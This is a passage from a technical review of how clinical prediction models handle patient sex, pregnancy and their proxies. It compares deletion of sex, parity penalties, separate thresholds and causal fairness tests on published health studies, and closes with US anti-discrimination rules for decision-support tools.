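Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that proxies can be sensibly separated from other variables. They argue that nearly every commonly used variable correlates at least partly with a protected attribute, and that some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision. Medicine is an extreme case, because sex affects body size, blood counts, hormones and the rate at which the body clears many drugs. A strict enough ban on proxies would remove creatinine from a kidney model, because men have higher levels on average.

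They propose asking first whether the protected attribute itself belongs in the model. If it does, they argue, there is no reason to dispute the proxies, because the model already has the information they would reveal. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending and gives women and men with the same history the same score. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who applies one cut-off to everyone would therefore detain some women while releasing men who pose a higher risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

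The argument works well for pregnancy status in a kidney model. If the model may use sex, a pregnancy field adds no information about sex, and deleting it would bring back the missed kidney injuries. But this holds only if using sex is justified in that particular model. If the sex variable reflects differences in care, its proxies matter again because they can carry the same differences. Pregnancy status is also sensitive information, so a good reason to use sex does not by itself justify asking every patient whether she is pregnant.

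A narrower definition of a proxy would avoid many of these problems. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve treats an input as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the protected group. Sharma objects that whether an input is a proxy then depends on what the model predicts, but in medicine that is an advantage. Pregnancy changes creatinine among women, so under this definition it is not a proxy for sex in a kidney model. The title "Mrs" in a patient's record would be a proxy, since it should add nothing once the model includes sex. A developer can check an input by including sex in the model and testing whether the input still improves predictions.

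Some people support removing sex and its proxies because, in a just society, sex would not affect how anyone is treated. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) warn against basing rules for the actual world directly on a picture of a just one. They argue that closing a gap without asking what caused it can make an injustice worse, as when race-blind policy blocks efforts to repair past discrimination. Medicine adds a further difficulty because some differences related to sex, such as the lower creatinine caused by pregnancy, would exist even in a just society.

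### Training for equal rates without using sex

Some developers want a model that selects women and men at equal rates without using sex as an input. One family of methods attempts this by using each person's sex only during training, to penalise unequal selection rates. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes and show that they can harm the people they are meant to help.

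Lipton and colleagues' first demonstration uses 2,000 invented job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Women averaged five years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model trained on these records selects candidates by experience, so it picks more men. When Lipton and colleagues added the penalty, the model scored long-haired candidates higher, and the hiring rates became nearly equal. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience were no longer hired, while several long-haired men were hired whose experience alone would not have been enough.

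Because sex is not among its inputs, the model can raise women's hiring rate only by raising the scores of people whose other data resemble a typical woman's. It therefore uses hair length, which has no bearing on the job but is the best available indicator of sex.

If the other inputs reveal sex completely, a sufficiently flexible model can rebuild it and make the same decisions as a model that receives sex directly. An inspector reading the list of inputs would not notice this. Lipton and colleagues add that the method gives developers a reason to collect inputs that predict sex and nothing else, because these make it easier to equalise the rates.

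They also prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate rule uses sex to estimate each person's chances and then applies a separate threshold to each group. Suppose women are selected at a lower rate than men, and a developer has to bring the two rates closer together. The changes that lose the least accuracy are selecting the women just below the cut-off and dropping the men just above it, since those were the closest calls. Separate thresholds make these changes. A model without sex as an input has to rely on other features that correlate with it, so it leaves some close calls unchanged and changes clearer ones. It can be as accurate as separate thresholds only if it makes the same decisions.

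The second demonstration uses real applications from about 9,000 people to a master's programme at a large American university. The university had admitted women and men at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues simulated bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining inputs predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. In the half of the data held back for testing, the penalty changed 43 applicants from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, all with profiles more typical of men. The penalty could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for women and men raised it to about 100% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

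In medicine, where the model guides testing rather than hiring, the harm can fall on atypical patients of both sexes. Suppose a developer trains a sex-blind heart disease model with a penalty for flagging women and men at different rates. If height is an input, the model may learn to raise the scores of short people. A tall woman whose risk justifies a test might then miss it, and a short man at low risk might get one he does not need. The penalty also distorts the predicted risks, so an output of 10% no longer means a 10% chance of disease, and clinicians cannot sensibly compare it with a treatment threshold.

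Lipton and colleagues used no medical data, and equal selection rates are rarely a sensible aim when a disease is more common in one sex. Their proof also assumes that the developer knows each person's true probability of the outcome, which a small hospital dataset cannot provide. The mechanism should still operate wherever a developer demands equal rates and withholds sex, but these experiments don't show how large the effect is in clinical models.

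### Tests on health data

*Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (Yuan, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of deleting a proxy, using a model that predicted thyroid disease from 3,772 Australian records. The researchers deleted one of the model's most important inputs because it correlated strongly with gender, and kept the rest. Recall (sensitivity) fell from 96.7% to 95.9% for women and from 98.8% to 98.7% for men, widening the existing gap. The change is small, and Yuan and colleagues warn that such differences may not be statistically significant in datasets of this size. They do not name the deleted input, so a doctor cannot judge whether it mattered for diagnosis. The result weakly suggests that deleting proxies can hurt women more than men.

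A much larger test, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026), used answers from 442,067 people in a US telephone health survey. The models had to identify the 25,108 who said a doctor had told them they had had a heart attack. The researchers set one threshold for everyone, chosen to find at least 85% of cases overall. At that threshold, the main model found 75.4% of cases in women and 89.0% in men.

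The main model adds up a separate score for each input and for certain pairs of inputs, so the researchers could see what sex contributed and edit it. They compared several repairs, each of which kept overall sensitivity at about 85%. The table gives averages over five runs. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag.

| Version | Gap in sensitivity between men and women | Specificity | Extra false alarms per 100,000 people screened |
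|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, sex included | 12.8 points | 67.9% | – |
| Sex terms deleted | 4.3 points | 64.8% | About 2,900 |
| Separate thresholds for women and men | 1.3 points | 66.3% | About 1,500 |

Deleting sex left a third of the gap and reduced specificity more than any other repair. Separate thresholds nearly closed the gap and added about half as many false alarms. Shrinking the sex terms also did better than deleting them, with a gap of 4.1 points and a specificity of 67.0%. This pattern is what Lipton and colleagues' proof would lead us to expect, although the proof concerns selection rates, not sensitivity.

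Deleting the sex terms removed two thirds of the disparity in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study, which suggests that proxies do not account for most of it, contrary to their conclusion. The remaining third could come from proxies that stayed among the inputs, such as height, or from real differences in health between women and men who have had heart attacks.

The researchers tested deletion by setting the sex terms to zero in the finished model without refitting it, so the other weights were still those fitted with sex included. A refitted sex-blind model might lose less specificity, or it might leave a larger gap by making more use of height. Label bias could also mean that the model's true sensitivity for women is lower than 75.4%, because women whose heart attacks doctors missed would answer "no" in the survey.

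Separate thresholds also have a drawback, because finding more of the women's cases means flagging women at a lower predicted risk than men. Flagged women were already 3.8 percentage points less likely than flagged men to have had a heart attack, and separate thresholds widened the gap to 7.0 points. After deletion the gap was 8.3 points, so deletion did worse on this measure too.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, tested unawareness by removing sex from models that predict who will die sooner. Their data covered 7,874 people aged 50 or over in one Minnesota county. For each pair of a man and a woman, they checked whether the model gave the higher risk to the person who died first. The model with sex was right in 80% of pairs in which the man died first but in only 43% of pairs in which the woman did. The model without sex was right in 64% and 63% of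 these pairs, respectively. Removing sex hardly changed accuracy for pairs of men or pairs of women.

Wang and colleagues then made sex easier to infer by adding one unit to the level of one blood protein and subtracting one unit from another for every woman in the data. The sex-blind model was now right in 77% of pairs in which the man died first and 46% of those in which the woman did, a gap of 31 points. They describe this as the largest gap of any of their models, but their results show a gap of 38 points for the model that includes sex. The shift undid most of the effect of deleting sex because the model could now infer sex from the two proteins together.

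A gap of this kind can be fair. If men in the county did die younger, an accurate model will usually assign the higher risk to the man in a pair of one man and one woman, and it will be wrong when the woman dies first. Deleting sex made the model better at identifying those women and worse at identifying the men who died first. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the model is used. The change matters most when the model ranks people for a scarce treatment, and much less when a clinician compares each patient's risk with a fixed threshold.

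Using sex does not always produce a large gap either. Wang and colleagues also tested the sex-specific PREVENT equations for heart disease in about 20,000 American patients. The equations ranked the two patients' risk correctly in 81.5% of man-woman pairs in which the man fell ill first, and in 75.5% of those in which the woman did.

### When removal is harmless or right

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a developer can safely remove a protected attribute that adds no predictive power. Yuan and colleagues found that gender added almost none when they predicted length of hospital stay from 46,630 intensive care records. Deleting it left the AUC at 0.68 and slightly narrowed the difference in AUC between men and women, from 0.018 to 0.012. In such cases the sex-blind model is simpler and raises fewer objections, but the developer should still compare decisions as well as AUCs, for the reasons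 given earlier.

Removing sex from the inputs is right when the developer can replace it with something better, such as cystatin C in a kidney model or an organ inventory for screening reminders. It is also right to remove inputs that reveal sex and have no medical meaning, most clearly first names and titles in clinical notes. In tests by Young and Matthews, swapping a patient's sex and first name changed language models' urgency ratings, though a first name has no bearing on how urgently someone needs care. Removing pregnancy status makes sense only where the recommendation would be the same whether or not the patient is pregnant.

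Label bias is the hardest case. The invented hospital described earlier recorded heart disease in 9% of men and 6% of women, although the true rate was 10% for both. A sex-blind model trained on those records predicts 7.5% for everyone. If the threshold for scanning is 7%, the model recommends a scan for everyone and all the cases are found, whereas a sex-aware model would recommend scans only for men. If the threshold is 8%, the sex-blind model recommends no scans, so it also misses the men whose disease the sex-aware model would have caught. Removing sex spreads the error evenly but doesn't restore the diagnoses missing from the records, so whether it helps depends on the threshold.

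Deletion also protects women from biased labels only if sex cannot be predicted from the other inputs. Ceccon and colleagues added errors to the training labels of one group in seven datasets, two of them collections of medical images, and tested the resulting models on correct labels. Label bias combined with strong proxies produced far more discrimination than a shortage of data on the disadvantaged group. A developer who suspects label bias should therefore check how well the remaining inputs predict sex before relying on deletion. If they predict it well, the only dependable remedy is better labels, which could come, for example, from scanning a random sample of patients.

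A variable that a developer removes from the inputs should stay in the test data. Without recorded sex, nobody can check whether a model without sex as an input works equally well for women and men. *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026) describes a model built from intensive care data in which men outnumbered women. The data included sex, but the researchers did not use it as an input, to divide the data or to check the results. They rightly warn against treating the overall accuracy as evidence of equal performance for both sexes.

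## Requiring equal results for women and men, or for the same patient with sex changed

Removing sex from a model's inputs does not ensure equal results for women and men. In the heart attack audit, sensitivity still differed between men and women after the researchers deleted the sex terms. Other fairness constraints apply directly to the results. Group constraints compare women with men and may require, for example, that a model find the same share of ill women as of ill men. Individual constraints require that a patient's prediction stay the same if her sex were different.

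*Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (Parikh and Feragen, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to sort lung scans into four categories: healthy, COVID-19 and two types of cancer. The organisers score each entry separately for women and men, then average the two scores. This average doesn't directly penalise unequal predictions, although Parikh and Feragen say it does. A program that scores 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women gets the same 0.8 as one that scores 0.8 for both. The rule does stop a program from succeeding by neglecting whichever sex has fewer scans.

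### How a parity penalty works

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, as small as possible. A parity penalty adds a second number, which measures how far the predictions depart from a group constraint:

Total = loss + λ × penalty.

The developer chooses λ (lambda). Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it makes the groups' results more similar but lowers accuracy.

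A simple penalty for demographic parity is the sum of the squared differences between each sex's average predicted risk and the average for everyone. For equal opportunity, the penalty is the same sum calculated only among patients who have the condition. For equalised odds, the developer adds the sum for patients who don't have it.

The table shows the effect of the demographic parity penalty on an invented cohort of 500 women with a 6% risk and 500 men with a 3% risk. The loss is the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, averaged over the patients.

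| λ | Predicted risk, women | Predicted risk, men | Tested at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 3.0% | Women |
| 1 | 5.7% | 3.2% | Women |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.8% | Nobody |
| Extremely large | 4.5% | 4.5% | Nobody |

At λ = 10 the women's predicted risk drops below the threshold, so 30 ill women no longer get the test, and no additional men get it. The predictions are also wrong for both sexes, since the true risks are still 6% and 3%.

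### What equal rates cost when tests are limited

A developer can also leave the predictions alone and equalise the decisions. Suppose the hospital can afford 500 tests for the same 1,000 patients.

| Who gets the 500 tests | Cases found | Sensitivity, women and men | False positive rate, women and men | Net benefit per 1,000 at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the women | 30 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 5.3 |
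| A random half of each sex | 22.5 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | −2.6 |

Testing only women breaks demographic parity and equalised odds as badly as possible. Testing a random half of each sex satisfies both but finds a quarter fewer cases, and its net benefit is negative, so it is worse than testing nobody. Testing nobody also satisfies both constraints, so it is the best policy they allow at this threshold.

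The example is extreme because the model uses only the patients' sex. A model that also uses age, symptoms and blood results can identify the men at highest risk, so requiring equal sensitivity does less harm.

The example also assumes that the recorded risks are right. If doctors had missed half the ill men, so that the true risk was 6% for both sexes, each way of using the 500 tests would find 30 cases, and giving all the tests to women would be arbitrary. A developer who suspects label bias therefore has a better case for equal testing rates than one who trusts the records. Requiring equal sensitivity doesn't help in the same way, because the developer can measure sensitivity only among patients whom doctors diagnosed.

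### Penalties on real health records

The largest early test of parity penalties was the 2020 study *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. It used records of 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million people in an American insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The researchers tried six forms of penalty, each at ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10.

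Without a fairness penalty, the models were fairly well calibrated for each group but ranked patients better in some groups than in others. With few exceptions, increasing the penalty for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds made the models rank patients less well in every group, including the groups the penalty was meant to help. Calibration within groups usually also got worse.

Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. Some did little harm, and one improved the ranking of Black patients by readmission risk, raising the AUC from 0.66 to 0.69. But equal average predictions are a strange aim for some of these outcomes. In the Stanford records, 2.7% of men and 1.6% of women died in hospital, so a model predicting the same average risk for both would be wrong on average for at least one sex.

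A penalty doesn't always reduce even the violation it targets. When the researchers penalised violations of equal opportunity between women and men in the Stanford readmission model, the violation was about a quarter larger with the strongest penalty than with none.

The researchers acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate how much fairness constraints reduce performance, because other training methods enforce the constraints more exactly. They used the neural networks of their time, but a recent test on a newer kind of model had a similar result. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, added an equalised odds penalty to models predicting heart attacks, lupus, diabetes and schizophrenia, and report that the penalised models could not maintain reasonable performance.

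### Pneumonia: one gap narrowed and another widened

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tried a different way of equalising results. They trained an image model to detect pneumonia using X-rays from a public collection of 26,684, most of them from men. They tested it on 1,000 held-back X-rays, with 250 ill and 250 healthy patients of each sex.

They then trained a second version with two changes. The first was balanced sampling, which fed the model equal numbers of ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men in every training step. The second was adversarial debiasing, which works as follows:

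1. The image model condenses each X-ray into a set of internal features and uses them to predict pneumonia.
2. A small second network, the adversary, tries to guess the patient's sex from the same features.
3. Training improves the adversary's guesses, but also adjusts the features in the opposite direction, so that they become less useful for guessing sex.

If this succeeds, the model keeps the information it uses to detect pneumonia and loses much of the information that reveals sex. This is like deleting a column that acts as a proxy for sex, except that the proxy is a pattern inside the model.

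| Per 250 patients | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 200 | 201 | 205 | 215 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 73 | 69 | 55 | 63 |

The gap between women and men in false alarms shrank from 18 to 6, but the gap in cases found grew from 5 to 14. Two thirds of the reduction in the false alarm gap came from flagging more healthy men, which did not help women.

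Even so, this does not mean that the new version is worse for women. Among women, it found one more case and raised four fewer false alarms. Among men, it found ten more cases but raised eight more false alarms. Haupt and colleagues had set the decision threshold by a rule that, on this test set, treats one missed case as equal to one false alarm. By that rule, the net gain was five patients for women and two for men. If a missed pneumonia matters much more than a false alarm, as it would in an emergency department, men gained far more. The two gaps are not enough to compare these gains without weighting missed cases against false alarms.

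All these changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the new version, the plausible range for the gap in sensitivity ran from slightly in women's favour to 12 percentage points in men's. The researchers also set a new threshold for this version, which may account for some of the shift. Overall ranking hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.859 before and 0.864 after.

The adversary alone cut the gap in AUC between men and women from 0.045 to 0.003, while balanced sampling alone cut it to 0.027. Used together, they cut it to 0.026, about the same as sampling alone. A developer who combines several remedies should test each by itself.

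The original model may have given healthy women more false alarms because regions outside the lungs influenced it more in women's images than in men's. In heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model, 61% of the influence fell inside the lungs for women and 65% for men, and the share was lowest for women whom the model wrongly flagged. Breast shadows could explain this, but Haupt and colleagues did not test that, and such maps are imprecise. If breast shadows cause the false alarms, training the model to ignore them would be better than equalising the error rates, which would leave the cause in place.

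### Separate thresholds for women and men

Separate thresholds are the simplest way to equalise a rate after training. The developer leaves the model unchanged, checks how sensitivity and false positives vary with the threshold in each sex, and picks one threshold for women and one for men. The software needs the patient's sex to apply them, even if the model does not use it. A woman and a man with the same predicted risk can then get different advice.

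Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, tested this on 96 physically active people from an American university, all with an unstable ankle. Over two years, 28 of 49 men and 13 of 47 women sprained the ankle again. The model used 14 measurements, including sex, earlier sprains and balance. It ranked people by risk about equally well for women (AUC 0.78) and men (0.77).

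The researchers measured unfairness by the equalised odds gap, which is the difference between the sexes in sensitivity or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. With a shared threshold the gap was 0.384. With separate thresholds it was 0.164, a reduction of 57%. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Reinjured women flagged | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
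| Reinjured men flagged | 26 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Other women flagged | 8 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Other men flagged | 13 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

With separate thresholds, the model found two more of the women who were reinjured and six fewer of the men, so it found 30 of the 41 reinjuries instead of 34. False alarms fell from 21 to 18. Hwang and colleagues write that the method reduces the disparity without sacrificing overall predictive performance. That is true of the AUC, which no choice of threshold can change, but not of the number of reinjuries found.

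Whether this trade-off is good depends on the treatment that flagged patients receive. Hwang and colleagues suggest exercises for balance and ankle mobility, which cost little and carry little risk. For such a treatment, a lower shared threshold makes more sense, because it would flag more women and still flag all the same men. But they chose their thresholds by the same rule as the pneumonia study, and that rule gives equal weight to sensitivity and to the share of healthy people left unflagged, whatever the treatment.

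Hwang and colleagues also compared how often the model flagged each sex. Under the separate thresholds, it flagged women at 0.683 times the rate for men, which they count as a remaining disparity. The ratio is below the 0.80 that American employers use as a rule of thumb, but men were reinjured about twice as often as women. A perfect model would flag exactly the 28 men and 13 women who were reinjured, so its ratio would be 0.48 and it would also fail the rule of thumb.

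With a different type of model, separate thresholds nearly achieved demographic parity (the ratio of flagging rates was 1.001) but only reduced the equalised odds gap from 0.234 to 0.203. All these results depend on 13 reinjured women, so one woman's result changes the women's sensitivity by almost eight percentage points. The plausible range for the smaller gap in the main model is 0.04 to 0.43.

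### When different thresholds have a medical reason

A decision threshold should reflect how much good and harm a test or treatment does. If these differ by sex or pregnancy, the threshold should too. For example, a scan that exposes a fetus to radiation does more harm than the same scan in someone who is not pregnant, so it is reasonable to require a somewhat higher predicted risk of disease before ordering it. A developer can defend such a threshold to a patient because it depends on what the scan would do to her.

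A different problem arises when a model overestimates risk more for one sex, as the malnutrition model described earlier did for women. With that model, a shared threshold means treating women at a lower true risk than men. Separate thresholds could hide the error, but clinicians also read the predicted risk, so it is better to recalibrate the predictions for each sex and then apply one threshold.

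If neither reason applies, separate thresholds mean that one sex gets treatment at a risk where the other does not. In the heart attack audit, they flagged women at a lower predicted risk than men. A hospital may accept this to make up for missed diagnoses in women, but it should then be able to say roughly how many diagnoses doctors miss, because the right size of the correction depends on that number.

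Liu and colleagues argue that developers often don't look for the cause of a model's bias. They say most studies that report a biased model either stop there or retrain it until the groups match, which is less useful than finding the cause and leaves some models fragile. They cite breast cancer research in which a model did worse for some patients than for others. It turned out that Malaysian women were more likely than Singaporean women to conceal the disease and resist examination, so they reached hospital at a later stage, which no constraint on the model could have changed.

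They add that a gap between groups is often based on a single estimate, and that there is no agreed size at which a gap becomes unfair. In a large dataset, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to affect anyone's care.

### Changing one patient's sex

Counterfactual fairness compares a model's predictions for the same patient with sex changed, so it doesn't require choosing among group rates. The comparison can be made in two ways, and the same model can be fair under one and unfair under the other.

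The simple way to change a patient's sex is to change F to M in the record and leave everything else the same, which produces what Liu and colleagues call a "phantom". They find this comparison plausible for predicting who will be hired, but unreliable in medicine, because women and men differ biologically.

The causal way tries to avoid phantoms by changing everything that sex influences:

1. From the patient's record, estimate what is particular to her and does not depend on her sex, such as how badly her kidneys are damaged.
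2. Set her sex to male.
3. Recalculate the variables that sex affects, such as muscle mass and creatinine, and run the model on the result.

The two liver transplant candidates from the section on revised scores illustrate the difference. Their kidneys filter equally badly, but the man's creatinine is higher because he has more muscle. Suppose he is exactly the patient she would have been if she were male.

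| | Swap F for M only | Change sex and creatinine together |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney equation that uses sex | Fails: her estimate rises from 39 to about 52 | Passes: 39 both times |
| Old liver score, which ignores sex | Passes: 19 both times | Fails: 19 becomes 21 |

The score that understated illness in women passes the swap test, while the equation that allows for muscle fails it. The causal comparison gives the right result for both, but only because the example supplies the man's creatinine. For a real patient, nobody can observe how much muscle she would have had as a man, so the developer has to assume a figure, and the result depends on it.

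One way to avoid the assumption is to use only inputs that sex does not influence, as researchers proposed when they introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017. But this would rule out creatinine in a kidney model, and Kashyap and colleagues point out that sex could influence most of the variables in a health record.

Pregnancy defeats both comparisons. The swap turns the woman at 26 weeks into a pregnant man, as the first section noted. The causal version removes the pregnancy along with her sex, and his creatinine then returns to a man's normal level. He is a possible person, but he has no fetus, no risk of pre-eclampsia and no reason to avoid an ACE inhibitor. A model that predicts pre-eclampsia could satisfy counterfactual fairness only by giving her the same risk as a man, which is zero. (A transgender man with an M in his record can be pregnant, but the letter in his record is not what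 makes the pregnancy possible.)

Swapping the patient's sex is still useful when a clinician has already decided that sex should make no difference. Researchers used the swap this way to test language models' urgency ratings, changing the sex and first name in emergency cases. In such cases, a changed rating shows that the model is reacting to sex, but not which rating was right.

### Judging a decision by its reasons

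Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, propose a test that needs no imaginary patient. They look at which facts guarantee a decision, and they take into account that some combinations of facts are impossible. For a given patient, the test has three steps:

1. Find each smallest set of facts about her that is enough to guarantee the decision, whatever else is true of her. Consider only patients who can exist. If only women can be pregnant, pregnant men don't count.
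2. Discard a reason if another reason covers all the same patients and more.
3. Call the decision fair if at least one remaining reason contains no protected attribute. A stricter version requires this of every remaining reason.

Suppose a drug warning fires whenever the patient is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, the only reason for the warning is her pregnancy, which guarantees it. Being female is not a reason, because most women never see the warning. The decision is therefore fair if sex is the only protected attribute, but unfair if pregnancy is also protected, because its only reason is then a protected attribute.

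The test gives the same answers for a man who gets no warning. Either "male" or "not pregnant" is enough to guarantee no warning, but "not pregnant" covers all the men and most of the women, so step 2 discards "male". Without that step, the stricter version would reject a harmless rule because being male guarantees no warning.

The test can also detect unfairness that swapping the patient's sex cannot. Suppose a hospital's software refuses a scan to every woman, and a pregnant woman complains. No man can match her in everything but sex, because he would have to be pregnant. Under the test, "female" and "pregnant" each guarantee the refusal. Every pregnant patient is female, so "female" covers more people and the test discards "pregnant". The remaining reason is her sex, so the refusal is unfair. Cooper and Bousdira make the same point with a company that denies a bonus to a woman on a type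 of leave that only women can take.

The drug warning is good medicine, but whether it passes depends on which attributes are listed as protected. Cooper and Bousdira consider it natural to protect an attribute such as maternity leave alongside sex, but warn against protecting everything connected with it. For example, a person on maternity leave must have a job, but that is no reason to protect employment. They mention the "resolving variable" from earlier research, a variable that the protected attribute influences in a way experts accept as non-discriminatory. Pregnancy is a resolving variable for a drug warning but would not be one for a decision about a bonus. The list therefore has to be drawn up for each decision, and the logic does not determine what belongs on it.

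Another limit is that the method handles strict rules, such as "only women can be pregnant", but not tendencies. A program that refuses a scan to everyone shorter than 165 cm would pass, because being under 165 cm is enough to guarantee refusal and height is not a protected characteristic, although most of the people refused would be women. The strict rules must also match the records. If they exclude pregnant men, the checker will never examine the decisions about a pregnant transgender man recorded as male. Checking every decision of a large model may also take too much computation, though Cooper and Bousdira identify simpler cases that standard software can handle.

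### Blocking some routes from sex to the prediction

Path-specific fairness accepts that sex may influence a prediction in several ways, some of them fair and some not. The developer traces the routes and blocks only the unfair ones. In the version that Kashyap and colleagues use, there are three:

- The direct route runs from sex straight to the prediction. To measure it, the developer compares how often the model would flag patients as men and as women if their clinical records stayed the same.
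- The indirect route runs through the clinical record, which includes diagnoses, drugs and test results. To measure it, the developer keeps sex fixed and replaces the record with the kind that the other sex would have had.
- The spurious route runs through things that go along with sex without being caused by it. Kashyap and colleagues include race here, and also how often a patient visits a doctor, because people who go more often collect more diagnoses.

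Their pipeline has five steps. The developer defines the prediction and the protected attribute, estimates the three effects in the records, trains an ordinary model, decides which effects to reduce, and compares several methods of reducing them. They tested it on records from about 5.3 million patients of a large American medical centre. A program similar to a language model condensed each patient's history into 768 numbers, and a simple formula turned these into a prediction.

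Two of the four predictions involved sex, and one of these was which patients who already had narrowed heart arteries would have a heart attack. In the records, the direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The indirect effect was 0.8 percentage points, with a typically male record making a diagnosis more likely. In the ordinary model, the direct effect was 7.3 points and the indirect effect was 15.3 points. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the model introduced a direct bias against women that was not in the records.

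That conclusion is too strong, because the first set of figures counts diagnoses, while the second counts flags, at a threshold that usually flags many more people than will fall ill. In the invented cohort, the model is perfectly accurate and women's and men's risks differ by three percentage points, but a 5% threshold flags all the women and none of the men, a difference of 100 points. Some of the increase that Kashyap and colleagues found may be bias, but turning a risk into a yes or no would enlarge the difference even without bias.

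Their comparison of remedies is more informative:

| Heart attack model | AUC | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.812 | 7.3 points | 15.3 points |
| Without sex and race as inputs | 0.814 | More than 5 points | More than 14 points |
| Training adjusted to block the direct route | 0.809 | None | About 11 points |
| Keeping inputs that predict well and differ little by sex | 0.757 | None | 7.4 points |
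| Keeping only inputs that differ least by sex | 0.695 | None | 2.7 points |

Blocking the direct route barely reduced predictive performance, but reducing the indirect route lowered it considerably because that meant discarding clinical information. Deleting sex and race barely changed the effect through either route.

The second row of the table also shows a problem with the measurements. It reports a direct effect for a model that does not receive sex, when that effect should be zero. The model could probably still infer sex from the condensed history, and the researchers measured the effects with only part of that history to make the estimates stable. Some of the effect that passed through the rest of the history would then look direct. If so, "none" in the other rows may not mean that the direct route is fully closed.

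Kashyap and colleagues also predicted who would develop lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, among patients with at least one related symptom or drug. Men make up only 4% to 22% of diagnosed patients. In an experiment they cite, doctors were less likely to diagnose lupus in a man than in a woman with identical symptoms. Kashyap and colleagues therefore tried to remove the direct effect, which favoured diagnosing women. Deleting sex and race gave the best AUC, 0.726, but increased the measured direct effect from 3.8 points to 8.9. Keeping only the inputs that differed least by sex removed the direct effect and gave an AUC of 0.680, still better than the ordinary model's. The uncertainty range for each AUC is about 0.13 wide, so the order could easily change with new patients.

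Removing the direct effect of sex may be a mistake for lupus. The disease is much more common in women, so a woman with a given rash may have a higher risk than a man with the same rash. Removing the effect corrects for doctors' reluctance to diagnose men, but it also removes any real difference in risk.

### Who has to judge the routes

Judging whether a route is fair takes people who know why it exists, because no calculation on the records can show this. The people with that knowledge differ from route to route.

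| Route from sex to the prediction | Sensible treatment | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Women have less muscle on average, which lowers their creatinine | Allow for it, or measure cystatin C | Kidney specialists |
| Pregnancy raises filtration and changes which drugs are safe | Keep | Obstetricians and pharmacists |
| Doctors attribute women's chest pain to anxiety and order fewer scans | Block, or collect better labels | Heart specialists, patients, and staff who know how the hospital keeps its records |
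| One sex visits doctors more often, so its records show more disease | Depends on whether the extra diagnoses were real cases that others missed | General practitioners and whoever extracted the data |

Kashyap and colleagues choose their routes by reading the research on known inequalities for each disease, and say clinical experts would have to help select the final model. The 2020 study of parity penalties recommends also involving patient groups and accepting that the discussion may lead to a decision not to use an algorithm.

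The pipeline limits such a discussion because it puts the whole clinical record into a single indirect route. In a heart attack model, that route includes both a woman's past pregnancy complications and her doctor's habit of diagnosing anxiety. Experts might want to keep the first and block the second, but the pipeline can only reduce them together. To follow their advice, a developer has to divide the record into separate routes and have enough patients to estimate each one.

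## Legal duties, documentation and checks after release

Someone at the hospital has to be able to show why a model uses sex or pregnancy status, what that achieves, and whether the model still works. The experts who judged which effects of sex belong in the model will not always be available when a regulator, a patient or a new colleague asks. The law sets minimum requirements for this, which differ between the United States and the European Union.

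### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision on clinical tools, known as 45 CFR 92.210. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out three duties for hospitals, clinics and insurers:

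1. They must not discriminate through the use of "patient care decision support tools".
2. They must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify the tools they use whose inputs measure any of the protected characteristics, including sex.
3. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. The rule covers non-automated tools, so it applies to a stroke score that a doctor adds up on paper as well as to a neural network. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces the rule, excludes billing and scheduling software unless it affects clinical decisions.

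The hospital has these duties even when it bought the model. The developer has them only if it also receives federal money.

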